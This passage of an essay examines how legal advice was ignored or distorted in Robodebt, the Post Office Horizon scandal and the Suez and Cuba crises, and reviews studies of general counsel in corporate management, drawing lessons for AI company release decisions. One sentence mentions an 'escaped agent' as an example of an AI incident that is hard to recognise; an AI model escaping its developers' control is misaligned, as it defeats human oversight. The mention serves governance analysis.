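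The conclusion was passed on without the document. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in January 2015 a Social Services manager emailed Human Services to say that his department did not support the proposal. That month, a brief for the human services minister mentioned that the law might have to change. A later brief to Scott Morrison, the social services minister, stated that Social Services thought new legislation was necessary. But the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that none was needed. Holmes called this "a complete reversal of the legal position without explanation", in a passage quoted by the blog North Coast Voices.

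The lawyers in this case gave correct advice about the problem before the scheme existed, but their advice did not reach Cabinet, which made the decision. Cabinet received a summary by officials who wanted the proposal to succeed, and could not check it against the advice. Murati was in a similar position at OpenAI when she had only Altman's account of what the lawyers had said.

Part of the reversal was deliberate. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission.

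### The same answer three times

The government had several chances to correct the mistake. In January 2017, after the first wave of complaints, Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel at Human Services, told a senior colleague that the legal arguments for averaging were "weak". InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that he urged the department to get advice quickly from the Australian Government Solicitor. The department does not seem to have done so that year.

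Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal. An appeal might have produced a public ruling on the whole scheme. Carney's decisions were private, and each settled only one person's debt, much as GM had settled its lawsuits one at a time.

By September 2017, lawyers at Social Services had begun helping the robodebt scheme to continue. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, writes that they sought advice to justify income averaging when its lawfulness was already in question. Holmes found that the in-house legal teams of both departments were "compromised". Uber's embedded lawyer had made a similar shift.

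In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit the scheme's income averaging. The department never had the firm finalise the advice. An official could then say, truthfully but misleadingly, that the department had no final advice against the scheme. The government kept averaging incomes for another 15 months.

Averaging stopped in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that it was unlawful. The government had received essentially the same advice in 2014 and 2018 without acting on it. The 2019 advice came from someone more senior and more independent of the two departments, and nobody could set it aside as a draft. But by then the government also faced a test case in the Federal Court, which may have mattered more than who wrote the opinion.

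### What Australia has done since

Holmes made 56 recommendations, and the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all of them, at least in principle. One would require new policy proposals to state whether they need a change in the law and to include the legal advice. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, lists this recommendation among the most important. If the rule had existed in 2015, Cabinet could have compared the proposal with the legal advice itself. An official could still have attached a more convenient opinion, so the rule would work better if it covered all the advice a department had received, including drafts.

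Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The commission's inspector found that the commissioner had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from that decision (The Conversation, *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell*).

The commission then investigated after all, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was Withnell, and the other was Serena Wilson of Social Services, who in 2017 had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government. The commission referred neither for prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that there was too little admissible evidence, partly because criminal courts cannot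 use some of the admissions the two made to the commission.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared Morrison, who became prime minister after Robodebt began. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) says this overturns Holmes's finding that he misled Cabinet. The two inquiries disagree about what he should have understood, but neither disputes that Social Services had warned about the law and that the final proposal gave Cabinet the opposite impression.

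### The Post Office: lawyers as prosecutors

From 1999, Post Office branches in Britain recorded their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Many branches belonged to self-employed sub-postmasters, who had to make good any shortfall. Because of faults, Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, about 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, and 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation by 30 September 2026.

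The Post Office conducted many of these prosecutions itself, so its lawyers did more than advise. Moorhead (2021), in *Submissions to the Horizon Post Office IT Inquiry*, called legal work "the mechanism through which the victims of Horizon were harmed". Richard Moorhead, a professor of legal ethics, has studied the case in more detail than perhaps any other academic. He is not a neutral observer, because he also sits on the board that advises the government on compensating the victims.

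The Post Office had an early warning about Horizon in 2004, when an independent expert, Jason Coyne, gave an unfavourable opinion of it in the Post Office's case against a former sub-postmistress, Julie Wolstenholme. The Post Office Project notes that the Post Office settled the case instead of risking defeat. Settling was reasonable if the lawyers thought they might lose, but the reason they might lose also applied to every other case that relied on Horizon.

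In the summer of 2013, the forensic accountants Second Sight were about to report on problems with Horizon, the Post Office's computer system. Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, telephoned Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had helped to convict sub-postmasters. Jenkins said he had told Second Sight about bugs in Horizon. Clarke realised that Jenkins had not disclosed these bugs in court, and advised the Post Office not to use him as a witness again and to review its prosecutions.

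The Post Office followed Clarke's advice on future prosecutions much more than his advice on past ones. It largely stopped prosecuting on Horizon evidence. It also began a review of past cases, but Clarke's own firm carried it out and excluded cases from before 2010. Post Office Scandal's *Keeping their knees on Seema’s neck* recounts that the Post Office did not tell Seema Misra, whom it had prosecuted with Jenkins's evidence in 2010, that her conviction might be unsafe. Courts did not begin to overturn the convictions until 2020.

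In The Post Office Project's *Clarke II* (2024), Moorhead criticises even Clarke for his part in choosing the cut-off date, among other errors. Clarke has presented his mistakes as honest, or as reflecting the limits of his role. His position was awkward in any case, because a thorough review would have examined his employer's own prosecutions.

Clarke wrote a second advice in August 2013, after hearing that someone had told staff to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's bugs. He later told the inquiry that the Post Office had resisted disclosure partly because of "an almost religious panic" about criticism of Horizon, according to Newswav's *Post Office staff defended Horizon in ‘an almost religious panic’, inquiry told*.

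### A general counsel outside the boardroom

Susan Crichton, the Post Office's general counsel, was due to speak to its board about Second Sight in July 2013. She waited outside while the chief executive, Paula Vennells, dealt with the subject. In a note that September, Vennells complained that Crichton may have put "her integrity as a lawyer above the interests of the business". Crichton left the company later that year.

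Vennells told the inquiry that she had not known about Clarke's advice at the time. Whether or not that is true, Crichton's wait outside the boardroom illustrates why a lawyer needs a route to the board that does not depend on the chief executive. Such a route would not have guaranteed a different outcome, since Crichton might not have shown the directors the advice, and they might not have understood it.

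A later general counsel, Jane MacLeod, seems to have been part of the obstruction. In 2016, the barrister Jonathan Swift completed a review of the Post Office's handling of the complaints for its new chairman, Tim Parker, who did not share it with the rest of the board. Parker testified that MacLeod had advised him to restrict it to protect privilege. MacLeod declined to testify in person, so the inquiry could not question her. If Parker's account is accurate, a rule meant to keep legal advice from the Post Office's opponents also kept it from the Post Office's own directors.

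When sub-postmasters sued, the Post Office defended Horizon in court until 2019, and asked the judge to step down after he ruled against it. *The First Flat Earther*, a working paper about this litigation, suggests that people can become "bewitched" by their own analysis. Eigen and Listokin similarly found that law students came to believe in whichever side they had to argue. Flora Page, a barrister for sub-postmasters, blames a "myopic interpretation" of the client's best interests, according to Legal Futures' *"Myopic interpretation" of client's best interests led PO lawyers astray*. The eventual bill suggests that defending Horizon harmed the Post Office as well as the people it prosecuted.

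The lawyers were only partly responsible for the slow and hostile compensation process. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, argues that the organisation itself was the main cause. Lawyers may conduct an unreasonable case because a client insists, but they can also refuse. If they don't, executives may take that as reassurance.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has yet to rule on most of this. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its first volume, published in July 2025, covered the human cost and compensation. The chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised that Horizon had faults but "maintained the fiction" of its accuracy (Payne, 2025).

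The inquiry has yet to publish the part of its report that covers the lawyers' conduct. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) said in June that letters warning people of possible criticism might continue beyond 31 August, and no further volume appears to have been published since. The police are waiting for that part before they recommend charges. For now, the inquiry has made no findings about the conduct of Crichton, MacLeod and Clarke, and the evidence about them consists of documents, testimony and other people's analysis.

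### The five design features compared

| Feature | General Motors | Robodebt | Post Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Litigation lawyers answered to the general counsel | Lawyers worked for the departments running the scheme | The general counsel answered to the chief executive; outside firms depended on the client for work |
| When lawyers joined | Mostly after a crash led to a lawsuit | Before the government approved the scheme | Throughout, often as prosecutors |
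| Access to facts | Scattered across case files | Enough to give the right answer in 2014 | Incomplete until Clarke phoned Jenkins |
| Written record | Some staff avoided taking notes | Legal advice missing from Cabinet papers or left in draft | Clear written advice with a very small readership |
| Escalation | The defect did not reach the general counsel until 2014 | Lawyers had no effective route to Cabinet | The general counsel waited outside the boardroom |

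Robodebt suggests that early legal advice is not enough, because the scheme went ahead after lawyers had given the right answer. The Post Office case shows that written records are not enough either. Clarke's 2013 advice was clear, but it could not protect people who never saw it. A record helps when it reaches someone with the authority to act and less reason to ignore it.

For an AI company, the easiest precaution would be to attach the lawyer's final advice to any board paper on approving a release or reviewing an incident. If the legal position changed between two drafts, the paper would have to include the reason. This would help a lawyer whose colleagues ignore or misreport her advice, but not one who had persuaded herself that the release was fine. In that case, the company would need a second lawyer who had not worked on the launch, did not report to her and could read the same test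 results.

### Why three disasters cannot settle the question

Escalation failed in all three organisations, but that alone does not show that poor escalation causes disasters, because it may be just as common in organisations that avoided them. Public inquiries do not examine those organisations, so nobody knows how common it is overall. If poor escalation made no difference to safety and 90 per cent of large organisations had it, three chosen at random would all have it 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If only 20 per cent had it, the chance would be less than 1 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), and finding it in all three would be striking.

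Moorhead (2024), in *Frail Professionalism*, describes the Post Office scandal as "not one case but hundreds, arguably thousands". With so many prosecutions, it is unlikely that one careless lawyer caused the failures. But the cases shared a client, a computer system and often the same law firms, so they are not independent tests of whether legal advice works.

Inquiries, like the leaks and lawsuits about AI companies, can show how legal advice fails but not how often it succeeds. An auditor could look for successes by checking what happened to a random sample of proposals that lawyers had questioned, including those that departments dropped.

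## Company statistics on lawyers in top management

American listed companies report their top executives' pay every year, and their insiders report their share trades. Researchers in accounting, finance and law have used these records to compare companies that give a lawyer a particular power or rank with companies that don't. Unlike inquiries, which study organisations after something has gone wrong, this research can include companies where nothing has.

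Companies choose their own top managers, so if companies with powerful lawyers commit less fraud, the lawyers may have prevented it, or honest companies may be more willing to promote lawyers. The studies vary considerably in how well they separate these explanations.

### Approving insiders' trades

The clearest results concern a rule that the general counsel must approve insiders' share trades. Executives and directors often know how their company is doing before the public does, and it is illegal for them to trade its shares on important information of that kind. Many companies therefore restrict insiders' trades around events such as earnings announcements, and many require this approval for each trade.

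*Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor, 2011) compared trades under both kinds of rule. A 2008 draft drew on the trading policies of 260 American companies, according to Law Department Management Blog's *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*. About 80 per cent of the companies in the study required the general counsel's approval. The table gives insiders' average risk-adjusted returns, with the daily figure multiplied by 180.

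| Type of trade | Return per day | Return over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Approval not required | 0.03% | 5.4% |
| Approval required | −0.01% | −1.8% |
| Inside a restricted period, without approval | 0.06% | 10.8% |
| Inside a restricted period, with approval | −0.01% | −1.8% |

Insiders who needed a lawyer's approval to trade made no abnormal profit. Their abnormal profit was 7.2 percentage points lower overall than that of insiders who did not need approval, and 12.6 points lower during restricted periods. Insiders' purchases predicted better-than-expected earnings only when the lawyer had not approved them, which suggests that the lawyer's approval screened out trades based on private knowledge.

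The restricted periods did little on their own. About 24 per cent of trades took place during them, and those made without the lawyer's approval were especially profitable. The written rule seems to have worked much better when a particular person had to apply it.

Jagolinzer and colleagues found that the approval rule was more common at companies where insiders had a larger information advantage over the public, so a smaller advantage is unlikely to explain the lower insider profits at those companies. The difference in profits remained when they matched companies on that advantage, and the companies with the rule had not had lower insider profits in earlier years. These checks make it fairly likely that the rule itself reduced the profits, though some insiders may have dropped a trade to avoid asking for approval, rather than because the lawyer refused it.

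An insider's trade is easy for the general counsel to approve or refuse. She usually knows when the next earnings announcement is due, and a refusal costs the insider but not the company. A model release is harder to judge. Refusing it could cost the company a great deal, and she may depend on the head of product for the facts.

### Why rank is a blunter measure

Most other studies count a general counsel as influential if she is among the company's five best-paid executives. Her pay shows that the company values her, but not which meetings she attended or whether anyone took her advice. In the trading study, the researchers know the lawyer's task from the rule and can measure what happened to the same trades. A study of rank has to connect her pay to an outcome such as the number of lawsuits against the whole company, which also depends on thousands of other people.

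*Executive Lawyers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016) covers more than 3,000 large and medium-sized American companies from 1995 to 2012. The share of these companies with a lawyer among their top-paid executives rose from 33 to 44 per cent over that period.

The researchers first followed general counsel who moved between companies. If a company's record changes when a particular lawyer arrives or leaves, individual lawyers probably affect it. Differences between lawyers explained an extra 4.5 percentage points of the variation in compliance failures (accounting violations and illegal insider trading) and an extra 7.2 points of the variation in monitoring failures (measured by securities fraud suits and other litigation). On average across all the measures, lawyers explained about half as much as chief executives did. But lawyers who change companies may be unusually good or bad.

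Morse and colleagues compared 536 companies that hired an executive lawyer with 792 similar companies that did not. They matched the companies by year, industry and estimated likelihood of hiring such a lawyer, based on factors such as size, debt and past violations. They measured how each company's record changed from the two years before the hire to the two years after it, and subtracted the change at the matched companies. This removes constant differences between companies and trends that affect both groups equally. Compliance failures fell by about 50 per cent and monitoring failures by about 32 per cent.

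Something else could still have changed when the company hired the lawyer. A company expecting trouble might hire a lawyer as a precaution, which would make her look less effective than she was, and Morse and colleagues think bias in this direction is more likely. But a board that has decided to clean up the company could hire a lawyer and better accountants together, and the accountants' effect would then be attributed to her. The researchers looked for other reforms and found no change in the independence of the board, the power of shareholders, or the share of the company that institutions owned, but none of these measures would detect better accountants.

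### How large is a 50 per cent reduction?

One estimate behind the 50 per cent figure covers accounting misconduct that led to an SEC enforcement notice. Before the hire, about 3.3 per cent of companies committed such misconduct in any given year. Afterwards, the chance that a company would do so at some point in a two-year period fell by 3.3 percentage points compared with the matched companies. That is about 1.65 points a year, or half the earlier annual rate.

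Among 100 companies that hired a lawyer, about three fewer would commit detected accounting misconduct over two years. This estimate is imprecise. Its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance, is 1.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 6.2 points, which is a reduction of about 5 to 95 per cent from the original rate.

The estimates also changed between versions. Smith School of Business' *Are Internal Watchdogs More Like Bloodhounds or Poodles?* summarises an earlier draft, which estimated that executive lawyers reduced securities fraud by 43 per cent. The 2016 version, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, gives a reduction of 31 or 32 per cent. The evidence that breaches fell is stronger than the evidence for how much they fell.

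### Fewer violations, or fewer that anyone catches

The SEC can issue a notice only about something it has detected, so a clever lawyer could reduce the number of notices without reducing misconduct. There is some evidence that this happens.

*An Integrated Analysis of the Corporate General Counsel's Impact on Accounting Choices* (Ham, 2015), a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, uses 36,220 yearly records from 3,395 companies between 1992 and 2013. Companies that pushed their reported earnings up were normally more likely to face an SEC enforcement action. This link was much weaker where the general counsel was among the five best-paid executives, even after Ham matched companies on their likelihood of having such a lawyer. Ham concludes that these lawyers advise companies on how to use their accounting discretion without attracting the SEC's attention.

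Companies with a top-paid general counsel also did better once a problem was public. When they had to correct their accounts, shareholders were less likely to sue them. Courts dismissed about 57 per cent of the suits against them, compared with 38 per cent for other companies. *Does the presence of a general counsel in top management affect securities class action lawsuits?* also reports a lower risk of litigation. These results could mean that the lawyers prevented misconduct, but good legal defence would produce the same results. The earlier draft by Morse and colleagues estimated that executive lawyers reduced undetected accounting fraud by only 9 per cent.

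Lawyers may also steer companies towards conduct that is legal but unhelpful to the public. In *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) studied whether high pay compromises a general counsel's judgement. Companies with highly paid general counsel used more aggressive accounting, but the lawyers still seemed to prevent violations.

A company can report a higher profit now by deciding that its machines will last twelve years instead of ten, because it then spreads their cost over more years. *The Role of General Counsels in the Implementation of Changes in Accounting* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) examined such changes in 84,638 quarterly company records from 2006 to 2022. Companies with a top-paid general counsel did not make significantly more of these changes overall, but they were more likely to make one that raised profits when they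 would otherwise have narrowly missed analysts' profit forecasts.

At companies with a top-paid general counsel, the revised profits predicted future cash worse than the original figures would have, while at other companies they predicted it better. The invented chief executive who wanted to require only half an evaluation was doing something similar. If a lawyer had helped him change the policy properly, that would have prevented a breach without making the model safer. Yu and colleagues found a weaker effect at companies with a stronger culture of integrity, more outside analysts or a specialist auditor, so the lawyer's influence may depend on who else monitors the company.

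Maryland Smith Research (2022) reports that companies with an influential general counsel announced bad news more promptly. The researchers inferred this from the stock market's reactions to earnings forecasts, assuming that investors react more strongly to news that a company has held back for longer. If general counsel also encourage prompt disclosure of AI incidents, that would help victims and regulators, but the finding may not carry over, because an incident such as an escaped agent is much harder to recognise than a disappointing forecast.

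### Paying the lawyer in shares

Top-five pay is an ambiguous measure because a lawyer among a company's five highest-paid executives may have enough standing to be heard, but she may also have more to lose by objecting. Morse and colleagues partly separated these two possibilities by looking at how much of a lawyer's wealth depended on the share price.

The researchers compared lawyers hired from law firms with lawyers hired from other companies. They assumed that those from law firms would initially respond less to share incentives, because they were used to avoiding risk and had built their reputations on legal work. They then tested whether larger share incentives were followed by more breaches among lawyers from other companies than among those from law firms. Because some companies give everyone large incentives, they also controlled for the chief executive's share incentives.

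Hiring an executive lawyer typically reduced securities fraud by 31.4 per cent. The reduction was only 6.6 per cent when the lawyer had high share incentives, meaning that she gained about $22,000 more than average for each 1 per cent rise in the share price. The incentives had no clear effect on compliance failures, perhaps because the lawyer signs the relevant forms herself and could lose her career over a false one.

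Morse and colleagues do not claim that the companies were mistaken. A board may want its lawyer to spend more time on new business and accept weaker monitoring in return. The result also depends on the assumption about lawyers from law firms. In the strictest test, it held for securities fraud but not for lawsuits in general.

If the same pattern holds at an AI company, a general counsel with a large shareholding would still check the safety report that California requires before a launch, but she might be less likely to ask what unfinished tests had found, because no form requires it. Companies could reduce this risk by paying her mostly in salary or by letting independent directors set her pay.

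A lawyer who owns company shares can also profit from misconduct she fails to stop. *Why general counsels don't stop corporate crime* (Guest, 2016) describes a study by Burcu Avci and Nejat Seyhun of shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2014. During the periods of alleged fraud, general counsel increased their sales of company shares by 63 per cent and sold more aggressively than other executives. Seyhun concludes that general counsel are "part of the fraudulent group".

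That goes further than the evidence. The frauds were allegations, and executives may sell more shares whenever the price is high, as it usually is before a fall that leads to a lawsuit. The shareholders' lawyers also choose the dates of the alleged fraud, and they have reason to include periods of heavy insider selling because it helps their case. Still, if general counsel were reliably independent, one would not expect them to sell more than their colleagues. A company that has its general counsel approve insiders' trades should at least have somebody else approve the general counsel's own.

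Lawyers may not suffer much when they fail to prevent misconduct. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bird, Borochin and Knopf report that chief executives and finance chiefs left more often after a shareholder class action, but chief legal officers did not. The lawyers' pay also rose relative to other top executives' pay. The researchers think companies judge lawyers less on preventing misconduct than on defending the company afterward. Gatekeeper theory relies on lawyers having something to fear, and these results suggest they have less to fear from their employers than their colleagues do.

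The researchers also found that a chief legal officer's departure did not make other executives more likely to leave. This is discouraging for a lawyer whose last resort is to resign, but the figures do not separate resignations over principle from retirements and moves to better jobs.

### Less spending on research

Ham found that companies with a top-paid general counsel had less volatile share prices and invested less in the following year. Their capital spending was lower by 2.9 per cent of the value of their existing property and equipment, and their research spending by 0.9 per cent of sales. The average company in his sample spent about 4.4 per cent of sales on research, so the gap in research spending was roughly a fifth of the average.

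The lawyers may have discouraged reckless projects or useful ones, since a lawyer is more likely to be blamed for a lawsuit than for an invention that never existed. Research spending falls whether a company cancels a drug that would have poisoned patients or one that would have cured them, so Ham's data cannot show which kind of project the lawyers discouraged.

His other results suggest a third possibility, that companies cut some of the missing research only to reach an earnings target. That research may have been neither reckless nor especially promising. Cutting research or advertising can raise the current year's profits, and it carries less legal risk than aggressive accounting because it breaks no accounting rule. Among companies that narrowly reached an earnings target, 61 per cent of those with a top-paid general counsel showed signs of changing their spending or production to reach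 it, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

The lawyers may not have caused the difference. Ham used matched comparisons to check his accounting and lawsuit results but not his investment results, and companies that do little research may be more likely to have a highly paid lawyer. When Morse and colleagues looked at what changed after a company hired one, they found no significant effect on research spending. *Executives' Legal Expertise and Corporate Innovation* reports that Chinese listed companies with legally trained executives had 17 per cent more patents on average between 2008 and 2016. Lawyers know how to obtain patents, so the extra patents may reflect more filing as well as more invention.

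Total research spending would be a particularly poor guide to how cautious an AI developer is. A general counsel who persuaded the company to spend more on testing its models could increase the total while making it more cautious.

### Lawyers on the board

*The Value of Lawyer-Directors in Public Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) summarises a study by Litov, Sepe and Whitehead of lawyers on the boards of listed American companies from 2000 to 2009. Having a lawyer-director was associated with a 9.5 per cent higher company value, or 10.2 per cent if the lawyer was also an executive. Directors have a vote and more formal authority than advisers.

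For a company worth $10 billion, 9.5 per cent is $950 million, a large amount to attribute to one director. Litov and colleagues argue that these lawyers help manage litigation and regulation and design the chief executive's pay. But successful companies may find it easier to recruit prominent lawyers. A company can also become more valuable by imposing risks on other people, so its share price is a doubtful measure of how restrained it is.

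Evidence on risk-taking bears more directly on whether lawyers restrain a company, and their effect seems to depend on the circumstances. Guernsey, Masconale and colleagues (2022), in *Lawyering Up*, found that banks with lawyer-directors took more risk in ordinary times and less in a crisis. They consider both changes efficient because both were associated with higher bank value. An AI company with a similar board might release models more readily in ordinary times and become much more cautious after an incident. This pattern would be useful only if the board recognised the crisis before the damage was done.

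Lenders seem to view a general counsel's promotion less favorably than shareholders do. Ham found that share prices did better in years when a company promoted its general counsel to its top five executives. *The Association Between Corporate General Counsel and Firm Credit Risk* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes later work in which he and Koharki found that such promotions were associated with higher credit risk. Lenders gain little if a gamble succeeds but may lose their money if it fails, so they may worry more than shareholders about a lawyer who has joined the management team.

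### The missing evidence on product safety

Almost all of these studies measure trading, accounting, litigation or company value. A general counsel who is good at preventing illegal share trades may not know whether a car's ignition switch is safe.

The study most closely related to safety is Zhang's 2025 doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*. It found lower rates of workplace injury and illness at companies with a general counsel in top management, and the relationship was stronger where other corporate governance was weak. Fewer injuries are better evidence of reduced harm than fewer lawsuits, because an injury is a harm whether or not anyone sues. But American employers generally record their employees' injuries themselves, so a lawyer could also lower the recorded rate by interpreting narrowly what counts as an injury. Workplace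 safety also has detailed regulations and inspectors, so a lawyer has more to rely on there than in most decisions about releasing an AI model.

*Supply chain in the C-suite* (2021) combined data on American consumer product recalls from 2010 to 2017 with data on each company's top managers, and found fewer recalls at companies with a chief supply chain officer. Researchers could repeat the analysis for general counsel in top management.

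The results would need careful interpretation, because a company can have few recalls either by making safe products or by refusing to recall dangerous ones. General Motors would have had a good recall record for most of the decade in which it left cars with the faulty ignition switches on the road. A better study would measure the time between the first reported injury and the recall, and check whether that time shortened after a lawyer joined top management.

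Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, which is too few to compare even with a good measure of safety. Morse and colleagues studied nearly 1,100 companies, and their estimate was still consistent with anything from almost no reduction in accounting misconduct to its almost complete disappearance. Researchers would do better to compare individual decisions within AI companies, as Jagolinzer and colleagues compared individual trades. A developer could record for each proposed release whether the general counsel had to approve it, what she knew at the time, and what harm the model later caused.

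## Three government crises compared

Governments eventually open the records of their gravest decisions, including some of the legal advice, so historians can follow a decision day by day. Three decisions to use force are useful to compare because lawyers had a different role in each. In 1956, Britain's prime minister kept his official legal advisers out of the plan to seize the Suez Canal. In 1962, government lawyers worked with the group advising President Kennedy on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 2003, Britain's Attorney General had something close to sign-off on the invasion of Iraq, but gave his final answer only a week before it began.

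### Suez: choosing which lawyer to hear

In July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, wanted to take the canal back by force. His government's official legal advisers were the Attorney General, Sir Reginald Manningham-Buller, and the Solicitor General, Sir Harry Hylton-Foster, together called the Law Officers. The Foreign Office had its own legal adviser, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice. All three thought an invasion would be illegal.

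Geoffrey Marston of Cambridge University traced what happened to the lawyers' advice in a 1988 study of newly opened government papers. Norman (2003), in *Tell us the reason why*, describes the study and notes that Eden received a summary of the advice. Eden therefore knew what his lawyers thought, which seems to be why he stopped asking them. Frontline's *The truth and the diplomat* (2001) reports that he called Fitzmaurice "the last person I want consulted" and complained that lawyers were "always against doing anything".

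Eden relied instead on Lord Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, who headed the judiciary and sat in the Cabinet. Kilmuir was a distinguished lawyer and had been a prosecutor at Nuremberg, but advising the government on the law was not his job. Head of Legal (2016), a blog that has reproduced letters from the Attorney General's file, shows how the disagreement developed. On 12 October, the Law Officers sent Kilmuir a memorandum explaining that self-defence could not justify an attack, because Egypt had neither used nor threatened force. Three days later, he returned a longer version that reached the opposite conclusion. He argued, among other things, that Egypt had accepted the canal's international character in an 1888 convention, but somebody in the Attorney General's office wrote in the margin that Egypt was not a party to it.

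Meanwhile, Britain and France had agreed on a secret plan with Israel. *The Suez Crisis of 1956 and Its Aftermath* (Lahav, 2015) describes how Israel would invade Egypt, and the two European powers would pretend to be alarmed and send troops to restore peace. The Law Officers and Fitzmaurice knew nothing of the plan.

Fitzmaurice had already warned against something very similar. He wrote that if Britain provoked an "incident", nobody would believe it was more than a pretext. He also doubted that ministers would care as little about world opinion after the event as they did before it. These warnings were predictions about consequences as much as legal advice, and they proved correct. By keeping him out, Eden lost a useful critic of the plan as well as a lawyer who might have called it unlawful.

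Israel attacked on 29 October. That day, Kilmuir told the Cabinet that a long blockage of the canal would cause irreparable damage to several countries. Egypt did later block the canal, but because of the attack. Kilmuir cited Humphrey Waldock, a professor of international law at Oxford. Norman writes that he was relying on a footnote to an article in which Waldock rejected the idea that damage to property could justify war. Apparently nobody telephoned Waldock to ask. Sutskever made a similar mistake when he reported Kwon's legal opinion to OpenAI's directors without asking Kwon.

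On 1 November, with British planes already bombing Egypt, the Attorney General complained to the Foreign Secretary that people would assume the government had asked for his advice. "In fact we were not consulted," he wrote, in a letter reproduced by Head of Legal. But in another letter that day, he suggested how a minister could defend the action in Parliament without relying on the law (Head of Legal, *The Suez file*, 2016). On 13 November, a week after the ceasefire, he told Eden that he supported the invasion but could not agree that it was lawful. He added that his position would become impossible if such a thing happened again (Head of Legal). He remained Attorney General until 1962.

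Manningham-Buller understood the law but also wanted the policy to succeed, so it is uncertain whether he would have stopped the invasion if Eden had included him. Fitzmaurice might have been harder to persuade, since he was still protesting in writing on 5 November, but he was an official and ministers could overrule him.

Norman wrote to press the British government to publish its legal advice on Iraq, so he had reason to make Suez look as bad as possible, but the letters support his main points. They also complicate the usual description of Suez as a decision made without lawyers, because Kilmuir was a lawyer, sat in the Cabinet and was involved from the start. If a survey had asked whether a lawyer attended the meeting, the correct answer would have been "yes".

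### Cuba: finding a legal basis for a blockade

Kennedy's advisory group, known as ExComm, first met on 16 October 1962, after American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The main choice was between attacking the missile sites and blockading the island. Bauer found that the main legal opinion took less than a day to write, but *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’* (Colman, 2019) shows that the lawyers had already started work before then.

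In September, some members of Congress had called for a blockade of Cuba, and Chayes had written a memorandum about the legal problems. A country at war could stop other countries' ships, but the United States was not at war with Cuba. Countries had sometimes imposed "pacific" blockades in peacetime, but these traditionally applied only to the blockaded country's own ships, so they would not stop Soviet ones. Around the same time, Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department concluded that if the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, international law would permit the United States to take fairly extreme measures in self-defence. When the missiles appeared, the government had what Colman calls an "off-the-peg" legal case that needed only small changes.

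Chayes explained in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that a blockade posed a difficulty because it is a use of force against neutral ships as well as Soviet ones, and the United Nations Charter prohibits members from using force. The lawyers and other advisers considered several ways around this problem.

The first was to ask the UN Security Council for authority. Leonard Meeker, Chayes's deputy, counted the likely votes. The United States needed seven, he expected three members to oppose it, and he was unsure about Ireland. Even if the United States got the votes, the Soviet Union would use its veto.

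The second option was to declare war on Cuba, which would give the navy a recognised right to search ships. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, saw legal advantages in this, and a former ambassador to Moscow thought the Soviets would be more likely to respect a legally established blockade. Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department thought self-defence was enough to justify a blockade without a declaration of war. Kennedy opposed declaring war because he thought it would create pressure to attack the missile sites.

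The third was the Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence agreement among countries of the Americas. If one of them suffered an aggression that was not an armed attack, the treaty allowed the Organization of American States (OAS) to respond by a two-thirds vote, with armed force if necessary. But Chayes had pointed out in September that the UN Charter puts enforcement by regional organisations under the Security Council's authority, so the Soviet Union could again block action with its veto. The government decided to argue that the OAS could act anyway.

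Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October. The Akron Legal News reports that the OAS voted for it unanimously the next day, and that Mexico and Brazil gave up their earlier resistance to joint action against Cuba. Chayes recalled that he ran to the White House with the signed resolution and that Kennedy then stopped everything else to sign the formal proclamation (Digital Commonwealth).

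The lawyers also influenced how the government named and defended the blockade. Meeker said that officials chose the word "quarantine" to avoid implying a state of war. The quarantine applied only to military cargo, not to food or other necessities, and the navy was supposed to turn ships away instead of seizing them. Chayes kept self-defence out of the formal legal case because he thought invoking it would suggest that each country could decide for itself when to use force.

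### What the recordings show

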